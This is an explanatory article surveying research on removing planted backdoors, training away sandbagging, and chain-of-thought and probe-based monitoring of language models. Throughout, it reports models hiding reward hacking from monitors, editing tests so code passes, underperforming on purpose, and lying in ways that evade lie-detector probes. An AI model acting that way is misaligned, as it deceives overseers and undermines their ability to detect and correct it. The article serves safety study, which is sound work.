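In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, researchers rebuilt the hostile-phrase model organism with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have about 70 billion and 8 billion weights. At first, every version wrote the phrase on 100% of prompts with the trigger. The researchers then tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, neither of which included the trigger. One used ordinary questions with helpful answers written by another model, Qwen, and the other used the same questions with answers Qwen wrote in the voice of a pirate. A method counted as successful only if the model stayed useful on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

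| Model organism | After training on helpful answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled reasoning | Backdoor mostly gone | Backdoor gone |
| 70B, no distilled reasoning | Backdoor remains | Backdoor gone |
| 70B, distilled reasoning, different optimizer | Backdoor remains | Backdoor gone |
| 8B, distilled reasoning | Backdoor remains | Backdoor mostly gone |
| 8B, no distilled reasoning | Backdoor remains | Backdoor remains |

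The optimizer is the rule that turns each gradient into a weight change, and it isn't obvious why the choice of optimizer should matter. Two other results go against *Sleeper Agents*. Distilled reasoning weakened the backdoor, and the most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model. The size result is only weak evidence, because Anthropic compared sizes under reinforcement learning and the replication used supervised fine-tuning. Three sleeper agents built by other teams lost their backdoors after training on helpful answers, with little damage to their abilities.

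Pirate training seems to work because the new style spreads to every prompt, including those with the trigger, so the model answers like a pirate instead of writing the hostile phrase. When the researchers trained the model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate style had masked the disposition without removing it. A developer who tested the pirate model with the real trigger would have missed the backdoor.

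Some backdoors also weakened or disappeared during the corrective training, then returned before it ended. The researchers could not predict or prevent this. Removal depended on the size of the training steps. At one step size, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that size it needed more than ten times as many. The aggressive settings that worked also lowered the models' scores on the ability tests, though the researchers expected further training to recover most of the loss.

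The same researchers then tested fifteen backdoors. Distilled reasoning again made backdoors less robust, but the optimizer's earlier effect did not recur. Backdoors were more robust when the researchers planted them by changing all of a model's weights instead of training a small add-on. For the more robust model organisms, pirate training cut the bad behavior by only about a quarter on average before math performance fell by a tenth.

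Trained behavior can also be fragile outside the laboratory. In a discussion of *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, one commenter reported on Chinese language models whose developers had trained them to censor certain topics. In most of these models, fine-tuning on generic questions undid the censorship about as well as methods designed to make a model honest.

These results weaken the general claim that standard training can't remove a backdoor. If almost any fine-tuning stops a planted behavior, a sophisticated method that stops it may have worked because the model organism was weak. Such a method needs to be compared with something as crude as pirate training.

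### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

Another common objection is that Anthropic's adversarial training never found the exact trigger, and that a developer who had it could easily remove the backdoor. Knowing the trigger does help a great deal. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) uses a known trigger to find the direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to the backdoor, then edits the weights to suppress it, without further training. For backdoors that insert malicious code, this reduced the success rate to 0%, with little change in the model's other behavior. But a developer facing real deception would not have the trigger either, so the objection supports the original warning as much as it weakens it.

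Some evidence suggests that a correction for one trigger can spread to others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) studied eight backdoors in six models with 1 to 8 billion weights each. Most of the triggers were sequences of three unusual words. Depending on the sequence, the model switched to French or German, changed the mood of its text, wrote in capitals or lower case, or produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers then trained each model to ignore one trigger by showing it text in which the trigger appeared and nothing unusual followed.

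This took 20 training steps. Only about 200 of the roughly 20,000 passages contained the trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger, or either letter-case trigger, also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any trigger had no effect on any backdoor, just as ordinary supervised fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*.

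To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much a correction changed the activity of each part of the network. They then added up the differences between the changes from two corrections. When the total was small, meaning that the corrections had changed similar parts by similar amounts, removing one backdoor tended to remove the other. In the invented calculation above, this would correspond to training on one prompt also lowering the weight a for another.

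The backdoors with fixed sentences were an exception, since removing other kinds of backdoor left them working almost every time. Anthropic's hostile phrase is also a fixed sentence, so removal may transfer least to the kind of behavior that *Sleeper Agents* tested with adversarial training.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes using the transfer deliberately. The defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, hoping to remove an unknown backdoor as well. The method relies on the observation that different triggers for the same task can cause very similar changes inside the model. There is less reason to expect it to remove a backdoor that works differently from the defender's own.

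Adversarial training can also work on the model's internal activations instead of its prompts. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, alternate between two steps. If h stands for the activations that a prompt produces, the steps are:

- attack: choose a small change δ that makes the bad answer as probable as possible, given h + δ
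- defense: adjust the weights to make the good answer more probable, given the same h + δ

It may be enough for the attack to push the model into an internal state like the one the trigger would cause, so that the defense can correct the response to that state even if the attack never finds the words that set off the backdoor.

Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on five models that gave harmful answers when a trigger was present. They assumed the developer knew roughly what the bad behavior was but didn't know the trigger. For comparison, they used direct preference optimization, an ordinary method that trains a model to prefer one answer over another. A separate model scored the answers for safety, with higher scores meaning safer answers. The table shows three of the five cases.

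| Trigger | Before training | Preference training alone | With internal attacks | With internal attacks, no trigger in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

The internal attacks made a large difference in every case. But the answers were still less safe with the trigger than without it, so the backdoor had not disappeared completely. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but don't confirm, the idea that the method removes the underlying circuitry. They tested only models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and the method was sensitive to its settings.

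Their other experiments give some reason to doubt that training removes planted misbehavior. They trained models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples of the forbidden text. On average, this closed 75% of the gap to the original model's performance, or 60% when the forgetting stage had included internal attacks. Knowledge isn't a disposition, but the result shows that much can survive a correction that looks successful.

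### Training away deliberate underperformance

Backdoor experiments usually involve behavior that is easy to recognize once it appears. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, is harder to correct because a bad answer may look like the model's best attempt. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones.

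Ryd and colleagues (2026) asked whether training can remove sandbagging when the overseers are weaker than the model. The details below come from The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models...*. One team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers on Olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming problems when instructed to, and the model did so in up to 90% of cases. This team had full knowledge of the methods the other team would use to remove the sandbagging, and could prepare against them.

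A second team tried to recover the model's real ability. The team had ten answers it knew to be correct and otherwise relied on a weak supervisor (GPT-4o-mini) or a very weak one (Llama-3.1-8B). The supervisor could write sample answers for supervised fine-tuning or score the model's attempts for reinforcement learning.

| Training | Share of real ability recovered |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the weak supervisor's answers | 85% to 94% |
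| The same with the very weak supervisor, mathematics | 40% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on ten verified answers | 83% to 99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone, mathematics | None in nearly all runs |
| Supervised fine-tuning on a supervisor's answers, then reinforcement learning | 88% to 99% |

Reinforcement learning alone failed, partly because the model learned to write wrong answers that sounded convincing to the supervisor scoring them. The training produced concealment, since the model's reward rose while its accuracy did not.

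When the team used only the ten verified answers as the standard, the supervisor's mistakes no longer mattered, but the model almost never gave a correct answer. If every attempt scores zero, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing about how to do better. Suppose a model answers correctly once in a thousand attempts. A batch of 16 attempts then has a 1.6% chance of containing a correct one. If fine-tuning first raises the success rate to 20%, that chance rises to 97%.

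Supervised fine-tuning avoids the difficulty because somebody else supplies the answers. Ten examples can't teach a model Olympiad mathematics, so the recovery must have come largely from abilities it already had and was holding back. This fits Clymer's expectation that a few examples of good behavior can reverse a tendency, at least one that researchers planted.

Fine-tuning on a weak supervisor's answers can also break the model's habit of answering wrongly, but the model may copy the supervisor's mistakes. This probably explains the low figure for mathematics with the very weak supervisor. Reinforcement learning could then improve on the supervisor's answers, because the model was now making honest attempts, some of which earned reward. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning worked even on a version of the model that had already learned to fool the supervisor, because fine-tuning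 damaged that skill enough for reinforcement learning to succeed.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar contrast between the two methods. Some model organisms can resist reinforcement learning by limiting what they explore, but supervised fine-tuning on benign examples quickly recovers the suppressed ability. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which models imitated a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. In that experiment, reinforcement learning largely recovered the models' full ability.

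Ryd and colleagues used short, single-step tasks. In a long research project, a model could do damage with one misread file or one subtle logical error, and an overseer would have more trouble providing good examples. Their tests also didn't distinguish deliberate sabotage from honest failure.

### Whether training reaches the misbehavior

*Sleeper Agents* and the sandbagging experiments seem to conflict on whether supervised fine-tuning removes planted misbehavior. The second team in the sandbagging experiments trained the model in the situation where it underperformed, so each good example worked directly against the bad behavior. In *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic's safety training never included the trigger, so the good examples did not work against the bad behavior.

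Ryd and colleagues tested this difference by giving their model organism cues that distinguished training from real use, so it could answer correctly in training and underperform afterwards. According to The Decoder, with the very weak supervisor the recovered share of ability fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. In some runs, fine-tuning reduced the sandbagging, but reinforcement learning then brought part of it back because the model learned to answer correctly only in training. The model, tasks and supervisor were the same as before, so the drop is good evidence that coverage matters. It also supports Clymer's prediction that more misbehavior survives when a model can easily tell real use from testing.

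Training doesn't always have to contain the exact trigger to remove a backdoor. Attacks on the model's internal activations may imitate the trigger's effect, and corrections for one backdoor can spread to another that uses similar parts of the network. Training a model to talk like a pirate affected its answers to triggered prompts because it changed all its answers, but the backdoor returned when the model lost the pirate style. Training therefore seems to have to reach the triggered situation, at least indirectly, to remove a backdoor, but that may not be enough to remove it permanently.

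The Decoder concludes that training and real use must look identical to the model, including the system settings, prompt format and surrounding information. Probes can sometimes detect a planted backdoor, but developers still have to know or guess which differences a model responds to. The cue for Anthropic's coding models was a date, which a developer could have covered by putting later years in the training prompts. A more capable model could rely on cues much harder to fake, such as whether its actions have real consequences.

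## What happens when a model is penalized for what it writes in its reasoning?

In OpenAI's 2025 study of the chain of thought, the misbehavior arose on its own while the company was training agents to write code. The agents often wrote out their plans to cheat, so OpenAI could penalize the plans rather than the cheating itself. Whether that stops the cheating depends on whether an agent needs to write out its plan in order to cheat.

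### What a monitor learns from the reasoning

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues measured how much reading an agent's reasoning helped a monitor, GPT-4o, detect misbehavior (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). The agent, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, had to complete programs so that all their tests passed.

Two hacks spread to nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other skipped tests. Both left recognizable text in the code, so the researchers could search for them afterwards and count how many each version of the monitor had caught.

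| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% |

About 77% of the better monitor's flags matched one of the two hacks, compared with 81% for the other monitor, so its better performance did not come from flagging everything. Some of the remaining flags may also have been correct, since both monitors were looking for any kind of cheating. Access to the reasoning also let GPT-4o oversee a model that was much better at programming. It found rarer hacks too, such as placeholder code on tasks with few tests. Nobody knows how many hacks both the monitor and the researchers missed.

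### Adding the monitor to the reward

For the next experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced agent on similar tasks. The agent could edit the tests, although its instructions told it not to. The researchers counted an attempt as cheating if the program passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the agent's edits. This measure misses other cheats, such as writing the expected answers into the program, but their inspection suggested that editing the tests was the easiest hack to learn.

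One agent was trained with a reward for passing the tests. A second agent got the reward only if it passed the tests without being flagged by a monitor that read only the agent's reasoning.

| Stage of training | Reward for passing the tests | Reward for passing with unflagged reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Little cheating | Little cheating, more genuine solutions |
| From about a quarter of the way | Cheating keeps rising | Cheating that the monitor misses rises quickly |
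| Late | More cheating, nearly all of it caught | Less cheating but still a lot, almost none of it caught |

In an example OpenAI published, the second agent's reasoning goes through several possible causes of a bug, and the agent then changes a test so that it can't fail. The reasoning never mentions cheating.

The researchers also tried using the monitor as a filter instead of a training signal. They had each agent produce up to 32 solutions to a problem and kept the first one whose reasoning the monitor accepted. With the agent trained only to pass the tests, the share of accepted solutions that cheated stayed low throughout training. The monitor could therefore stop most of the cheating as long as it wasn't used to train the agent. But by the middle of training, the monitor often rejected all 32 of this agent's solutions. The filter made almost no difference for the agent trained against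 the monitor, because that agent's reasoning already passed.

### Why light pressure helped

The same penalty can help at first and fail later, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that out of 1,000 early attempts, 100 solve the problem honestly, 200 cheat after announcing it, 4 cheat without announcing it, and the rest fail. If passing the tests is enough to earn the reward, only a third of the rewarded attempts are honest. If the monitor withholds the reward from the 200 open cheats, 100 of the remaining 104 rewarded attempts are honest, or 96%, so training at this stage mostly makes the agent better at programming.

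But the 4 unannounced cheats still earn the full reward. On problems the agent can't solve, they are the only attempts that earn anything, so training makes them more common. Filtering discards bad attempts without changing the agent, so it doesn't have this effect. Baker and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can shift the balance between good behavior and undetected bad behavior toward whichever is easier to learn and better rewarded.

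A developer would ideally stop just before the hidden cheating starts to spread, but Baker and colleagues could tell when that happened only because they had a separate measure of cheating.

The experiment made concealment fairly easy because the monitor did not read the agent's edits, where it would have had a good chance of noticing a disabled test. More complicated hacks may also require the agent to plan in writing, which makes its intent harder to hide. Baker and colleagues expect this obstacle to shrink as models become able to do more without written reasoning.

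### The monitorability tax

Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can tell, from what it reads, whether a model's behavior has some property, such as cheating. The reasoning only has to contain the information relevant to that property, in a form the monitor understands, and can leave out the rest of what the model computes.

To keep the reasoning monitorable, a developer has to forgo training against the monitor, which would have produced more genuine solutions, and rewarding shorter reasoning, which would make the model cheaper to run. Baker and colleagues call the loss of such gains a "monitorability tax", which a developer might accept by releasing a slightly weaker model or spending more on each answer. Some of the loss is avoidable. For example, a company that doesn't want users to see offensive or dangerous reasoning can show them a summary written by another model instead of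 training the reasoning to be presentable.

This advice conflicts with an older view in AI safety that rewarding good reasoning steps is safer than rewarding only good results, because a model can reach a correct answer by a bad method. Baker and colleagues accept that results-based rewards invite hacking, but they recommend keeping some training of that kind so that the model can reason freely. They also suggest that developers might supervise only part of the chain of thought.

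Even repairing faulty tasks may put slight pressure on the reasoning. If developers repair only the faults that the monitor detects, the hacks it misses still earn reward. Baker and colleagues found no evidence of this effect.

Another way to avoid rewarding concealment is to leave out the reward for finishing the task. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model that had sometimes exceeded its permissions or taken destructive shortcuts during early internal use. The company added training tasks that penalized such behavior but did not reward completing the work. This sets R to zero in the payoffs used earlier, so a hidden violation receives no more reward than good behavior.

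### The result on open models

OpenAI ran its experiment on private models and infrastructure. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) reproduced the effect on models that anyone can download. The researchers rewarded the models both for succeeding at the task and for satisfying a monitor that read their reasoning. One set of tasks contained basic programming problems that could be solved honestly. In the other, Largest Island, a model could earn the reward only by hacking. In both, the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

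The payoff model predicts concealment on an impossible task like Largest Island. The programming problems are more informative, because concealment appeared there even though an honest solution was available.

The researchers then trained linear probes on the models' activations while the models wrote their reasoning. The probes still caught a high share of the hacks after the written reasoning no longer revealed them. The training had changed what the models wrote without erasing the related information inside them, so this was concealment rather than removal. The result does not establish that the models intended to deceive, since a probe can detect that a hack is coming without detecting a reason for hiding it. It also leaves open how well a probe would work if training penalized what it detected.

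*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) explores additional training meant to make reasoning monitorable again, including in models previously trained against a monitor. A model that once again mentions its hacks in its reasoning would be easier to oversee, but it would still tend to hack.

### Penalties that never touch the reasoning

A penalty can affect a model's reasoning even if the detector reads only the final output. One reason is that common algorithms give every token in a response the same score, as Lambert observes. When the algorithm treats the reasoning as part of the response, a penalty for a bad answer also makes the reasoning before it less likely.

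Penalizing cheating detected in a model's output can be useful if it discourages the thoughts that lead to cheating, but it can also teach the model to leave those thoughts out of its written reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cheats planned in writing tend to be more blatant, so an output detector catches 80% of them but only 40% of cheats without a written plan. If every cheat earns a reward of 1 and each detected cheat also gets a penalty of 2, cheats with a written plan earn 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 on average, and those without one earn 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Training would favor reasoning that doesn't mention the cheat, even though the penalty depends only on the output.

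Another reason is that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output. A model trained to write answers that look acceptable may start to write reasoning that looks acceptable too. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility when discussing training outputs to follow usage policies. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists it among the known threats to monitorability, citing Drori and colleagues (2025), and adds that rewards that fail to capture what the developer wants are a further threat.

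Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, finds it very plausible that this spillover affects monitorability more than the small amount of accidental training on reasoning at OpenAI, described below. In its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do. He suspects that Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between the space for thinking and the space for answers, so training on answers affects both. The two companies' models differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the cause.

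Developers also put pressure on reasoning when they reward a model for keeping it short. Earlier researchers predicted that this would make reasoning harder to monitor, and confirmed it on toy tasks with one kind of length penalty. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared three methods on three reasoning models and a wider range of tasks. One method set a fixed limit on length, another set a target for each problem, and the third rewarded reasoning that was short compared with the model's other attempts. As the title indicates, training for shorter reasoning does not always do harm. These methods penalize length whatever the content, so a model has no direct incentive to cut the incriminating parts first.

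### Reasoning shown to graders by accident

A company can accidentally train against a model's reasoning. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error gave its reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer, office work, and a small set of science and technical problems. In some cases the reasoning went to preference models, which score how good a response seems, so incriminating reasoning could have lowered the reward. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

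Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but it found a small increase in the model's ability to keep secrets. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate in attempts with long reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8%. The error might have contributed, but Mythos Preview is also more capable than its predecessors, and at least two of them had the same error in their training.

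According to Redwood Research, a separate mistake had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning near the end of its training, affecting fewer than 0.01% of samples. Redwood suggests testing for such errors by changing only the reasoning in a finished attempt and checking whether the reward changes.

OpenAI built a system to search its past training for cases where graders had access to a model's reasoning, and it found some. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, a grader with this access scored 1.5% of attempts. The evidence in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* is mostly reassuring. OpenAI's measure of monitorability stayed about the same through the affected training stages, and when the company repeated the training of another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, it again found no effect. OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately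 exposed reasoning to graders, all but one of which exposed more samples than had been exposed accidentally in any released model's training. The reasoning did not change in the ways OpenAI was testing for.

The reviewer, who put the remaining worry at about a fifth of its original size, explains how an important change could escape such measurements. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the exposed attempts, and the grader penalized only those. Penalizing these attempts, about 15 in every million overall, might still teach the model to stop mentioning the desire. The monitorability score would not change, because the rest of the reasoning would be the same. The reviewer gives roughly a 3% chance that the accident suppressed something of this kind. A model changed in this way would probably still reveal a harmful action in its reasoning when it attempted one, but the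 developer would lose an early sign of the underlying disposition.

### How monitorable current models are

Concealment is harder for a model that has little control over what it writes while reasoning. Until recently, the evidence on this point was encouraging. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) tested a range of leading models. Each model's score was the share of cases with a given property, such as cheating, that a monitor recognized, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor cleared. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work scores 0.86. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0.

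Guan and colleagues found most models fairly monitorable, especially when the reasoning was long. Reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability, even at the largest scale then in use. The tests could detect a decline, since they flagged models that the researchers had deliberately trained with direct pressure on their reasoning. The study also gave a concrete example of the monitorability tax, in which a developer replaces a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can match the larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, but it needs more total computation.

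Another test, CoT-Control, directly measures how well a model can control its reasoning. Yueh-Han (2026) built it by adding an instruction about the reasoning to each of more than 13,000 existing test problems, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. A low score is good for oversight, because a model that can't follow such instructions may also be unable to hide a plan. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the scores of three successive models on reasoning of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens).

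| Model | Attempts that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The early CoT-Control scores support Clymer's view that hiding requires abilities a model may not have. They offer only limited reassurance, though, because CoT-Control measures whether a model can change its reasoning when told to. The agent in Baker and colleagues' experiment changed gradually under training, without any instruction.

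When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it said the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty and often left out the evidence a monitor needed. In several tests, the gap mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length, but it persisted in two others. In one of those two, on health questions, a patient's stated opinion influenced Astra's answers, but Astra justified them on other grounds in its reasoning.

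Astra can also do more without writing out its reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a human 30.9 minutes half the time, compared with 3.6-minute problems for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Baker and colleagues expected this kind of improvement to make complex hidden hacks easier.

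Some of OpenAI's tests suggest that knowing about a monitor can be enough to change Astra's reasoning. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was present, without asking it to hide anything, Astra wrote less and the monitor caught far fewer. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught them all. In a different test, OpenAI asked Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions, and knowing about the monitor made little difference. But when OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor recognized fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

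OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal a long calculation inside reasoning about something else, so a monitor can still observe the model's work on tasks that require extended written reasoning. Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI asked the model to misbehave or evade monitoring.

The cause of the decline is unknown. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not apply significant direct pressure to Astra's reasoning. If that's right, avoiding such pressure is not enough to keep a model monitorable. Training on outputs may have affected the reasoning too, but OpenAI hasn't established this. The company reports that Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, which did not happen with earlier models, and that this growth was correlated with the ability to work without written reasoning. Safety experts quoted by Fortune (2026) were alarmed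 that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that repeats some of the network's internal computation. They mainly feared that other companies would take the design further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

Lower monitorability also makes good results harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that the monitor missed more. OpenAI's other tests partly support the first explanation. A monitor that read only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with its predecessor, and OpenAI expects highly destructive actions to be visible without the reasoning. The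 flags are weaker evidence about subtle misbehavior, such as deliberately poor work that looks like an honest mistake.

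## What happens when the detector reads the model's internal state?

In the experiments on open models, probes still caught many hacks after the models' written reasoning had stopped revealing them. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in the model's activations by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A high total indicates that a concept such as deception is present. A developer could penalize what a probe detects rather than what the model writes, in the hope that a model can change its wording more easily than its internal representation of what it is doing.

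Some evidence supports this hope. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models, describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. In *hacktrace*, ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks produced models that cheated in 82% to 91% of their passing attempts. With a penalty from the main detector, cheating fell to between 1% and 5% of passes, and the share of all attempts that passed honestly rose from 5–8% to 27–32%. A separate model, GPT-5.4, judged which passes were honest, so the drop can't be explained by the detector no longer catching cheating, although GPT-5.4 may have missed some too.

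Many researchers still advise against training on a probe. The model may keep misbehaving in a way that the probe no longer detects, and the developer then loses an independent check. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Researchers have also trained models to evade previously unseen probes.

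### Three ways to train on a probe

How much a model can gain by changing its internal state depends on how the developer connects the probe to training. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate two ways in which training can lower a probe's score. In simplified form, let p(y) be the probability that the model gives response y, and q(y) the probe's score for that response. The average score is the sum of p(y)q(y) over all responses. A small update to the weights changes it by approximately

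Σ q(y)Δp(y) + Σ p(y)Δq(y)

The left-hand sum is the effect of giving different responses, and the right-hand sum is the effect of giving the same responses with different activations. Suppose half of a model's answers are hacks that score 0.9 and half are honest answers that score 0.1, for an average of 0.5. The average falls to 0.1 if the model stops hacking, or if it hacks as often as before but its activations change so that hacks also score 0.1.

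When gradients flow through the probe, each training step calculates how the weights that produced the activations affect the probe's score, then adjusts those weights to lower the score.

A developer can instead use the score only as a reward, like a grade from a human. Training then makes low-scoring responses more likely, but it doesn't directly adjust the activations to lower a given response's score. The probe still reads the model being trained, and each update shifts that model's activations as a side effect.

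The side effect can be large. In one experiment, learning to produce a certain kind of text was enough to change a probe's reading, without any penalty. A researcher collected answers from models that had learned to evade the probe during reinforcement learning, then used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on them. The probe's reading moved by −0.27, about as much as it had during the reinforcement learning (−0.25). Training on sneaky answers obtained by prompting a model, with no reinforcement learning, moved it by −0.13.

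A frozen copy of the model prevents this drift. The developer saves the original model, runs each response through it, and applies the probe to the saved model's activations. A given text then always gets the same score, so the model in training can lower its average score only by writing different text.

| Design | Can training lower the score of an unchanged response? | How the model could still evade the probe |
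|---|---|---|
| Gradients flow through the probe | Yes, directly | New activations or new wording |
| The probe only supplies a reward | Only as a side effect | New wording, or activations that drift |
| The probe reads a frozen copy | No | New wording |

### Lie detectors in preference training

A model can evade a detector that reads internal state just by changing its wording. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained models using a probe that read only the original model's activations. They built a set of about 65,000 conversations in which an assistant has background facts and a user asks about them. Each conversation comes with a truthful answer and one that the facts contradict. In one example, a faulty filter has caused an app to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive answer assures the chief financial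 officer that nothing unusual has happened.

The probe was trained to recognize lies using correct labels for 5% of the conversations. It then helped label the rest, with scores that imitate human raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless the probe flags it. A lie that the probe missed scored 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. Cundy and Gleave used the resulting labels to train Llama-3.1-8B, either with reinforcement learning or with direct preference optimization, which learns from fixed pairs of answers. GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' answers were lies, and agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

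| Training method | Lies the probe caught during labeling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| Direct preference optimization | 82% | 15% |

With reinforcement learning, the outcome changed abruptly. If the probe caught fewer than roughly 70% to 75% of lies, the model lied in more than 85% of its answers. This happened because reinforcement learning found the kinds of lies that the probe missed, and the trained models evaded the probe with very high probability. The payoff for an ordinary lie doesn't explain the result. If the probe catches a share d of lies, a lie earns 2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d on average, which is less than the 1 earned by a truthful answer whenever d is above one third. At a detection rate of 57%, the average lie earns only 0.29.

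With direct preference optimization, the model had less opportunity to find lies the probe would miss, because it never generated its own answers during training and so got no feedback on its lies. It lied in under 25% of answers at realistic detection rates, and the share rose gradually as the probe got worse.

The third factor was how strongly training held the model to its starting point. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for departing from a reference model, which developers usually add to keep the text from degenerating. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in roughly 90% of answers, and a strong one brought lying close to zero. With a probe that caught about 90%, the strength of the penalty mattered much less. At the weakest setting, the model opened every answer with the same cautious phrase about what "initial reports suggest",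 followed by a vague approximation. The model evaded the probe by changing its wording, since the probe's score for any given sentence could not have changed.

The evasion was often incomplete. Cundy and Gleave examined a model trained against a weak probe and found that many of its lies scored just below the alarm threshold but well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

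These results cover one dataset and models with at most 8 billion weights, which had already been trained for honesty. The answers in the experiment also differed only in whether they were true. A real developer has to let the model improve at its task, so keeping it close to its starting point may be impractical.

### What training on a toxicity probe did to the probe

Wehner and Fritz tested whether a probe still works after a developer has trained on it. They prompted Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, to respond to toxic online comments. For direct preference optimization, they sampled five responses to each prompt from the original model and paired the response with the lowest probe score with the one with the highest. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model to predict the toxic comments themselves while penalizing toxic activations, with gradients flowing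 through the probe.

Afterwards they tested the probe used in training, other probes held out of training, and new probes fitted to the trained model. In the scores below, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training | Toxic responses, before and after | Probe used in training | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training with a text classifier | 23% to 11% | Not applicable | 0.866 | 0.770 |
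| Preference training with one probe | 23% to 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Fine-tuning without a penalty | 22% to 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning with one probe | 22% to 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |

Preference training with the probe kept the signal intact, and did so better than preference training with an ordinary text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest this training encourages the model to preserve the features that distinguish preferred from rejected responses. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the training probe, but only from 0.974 to 0.942, and a new probe recovered the loss. Wehner and Fritz think the penalty mostly lowered every score while leaving toxic text ranked above harmless text, so a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

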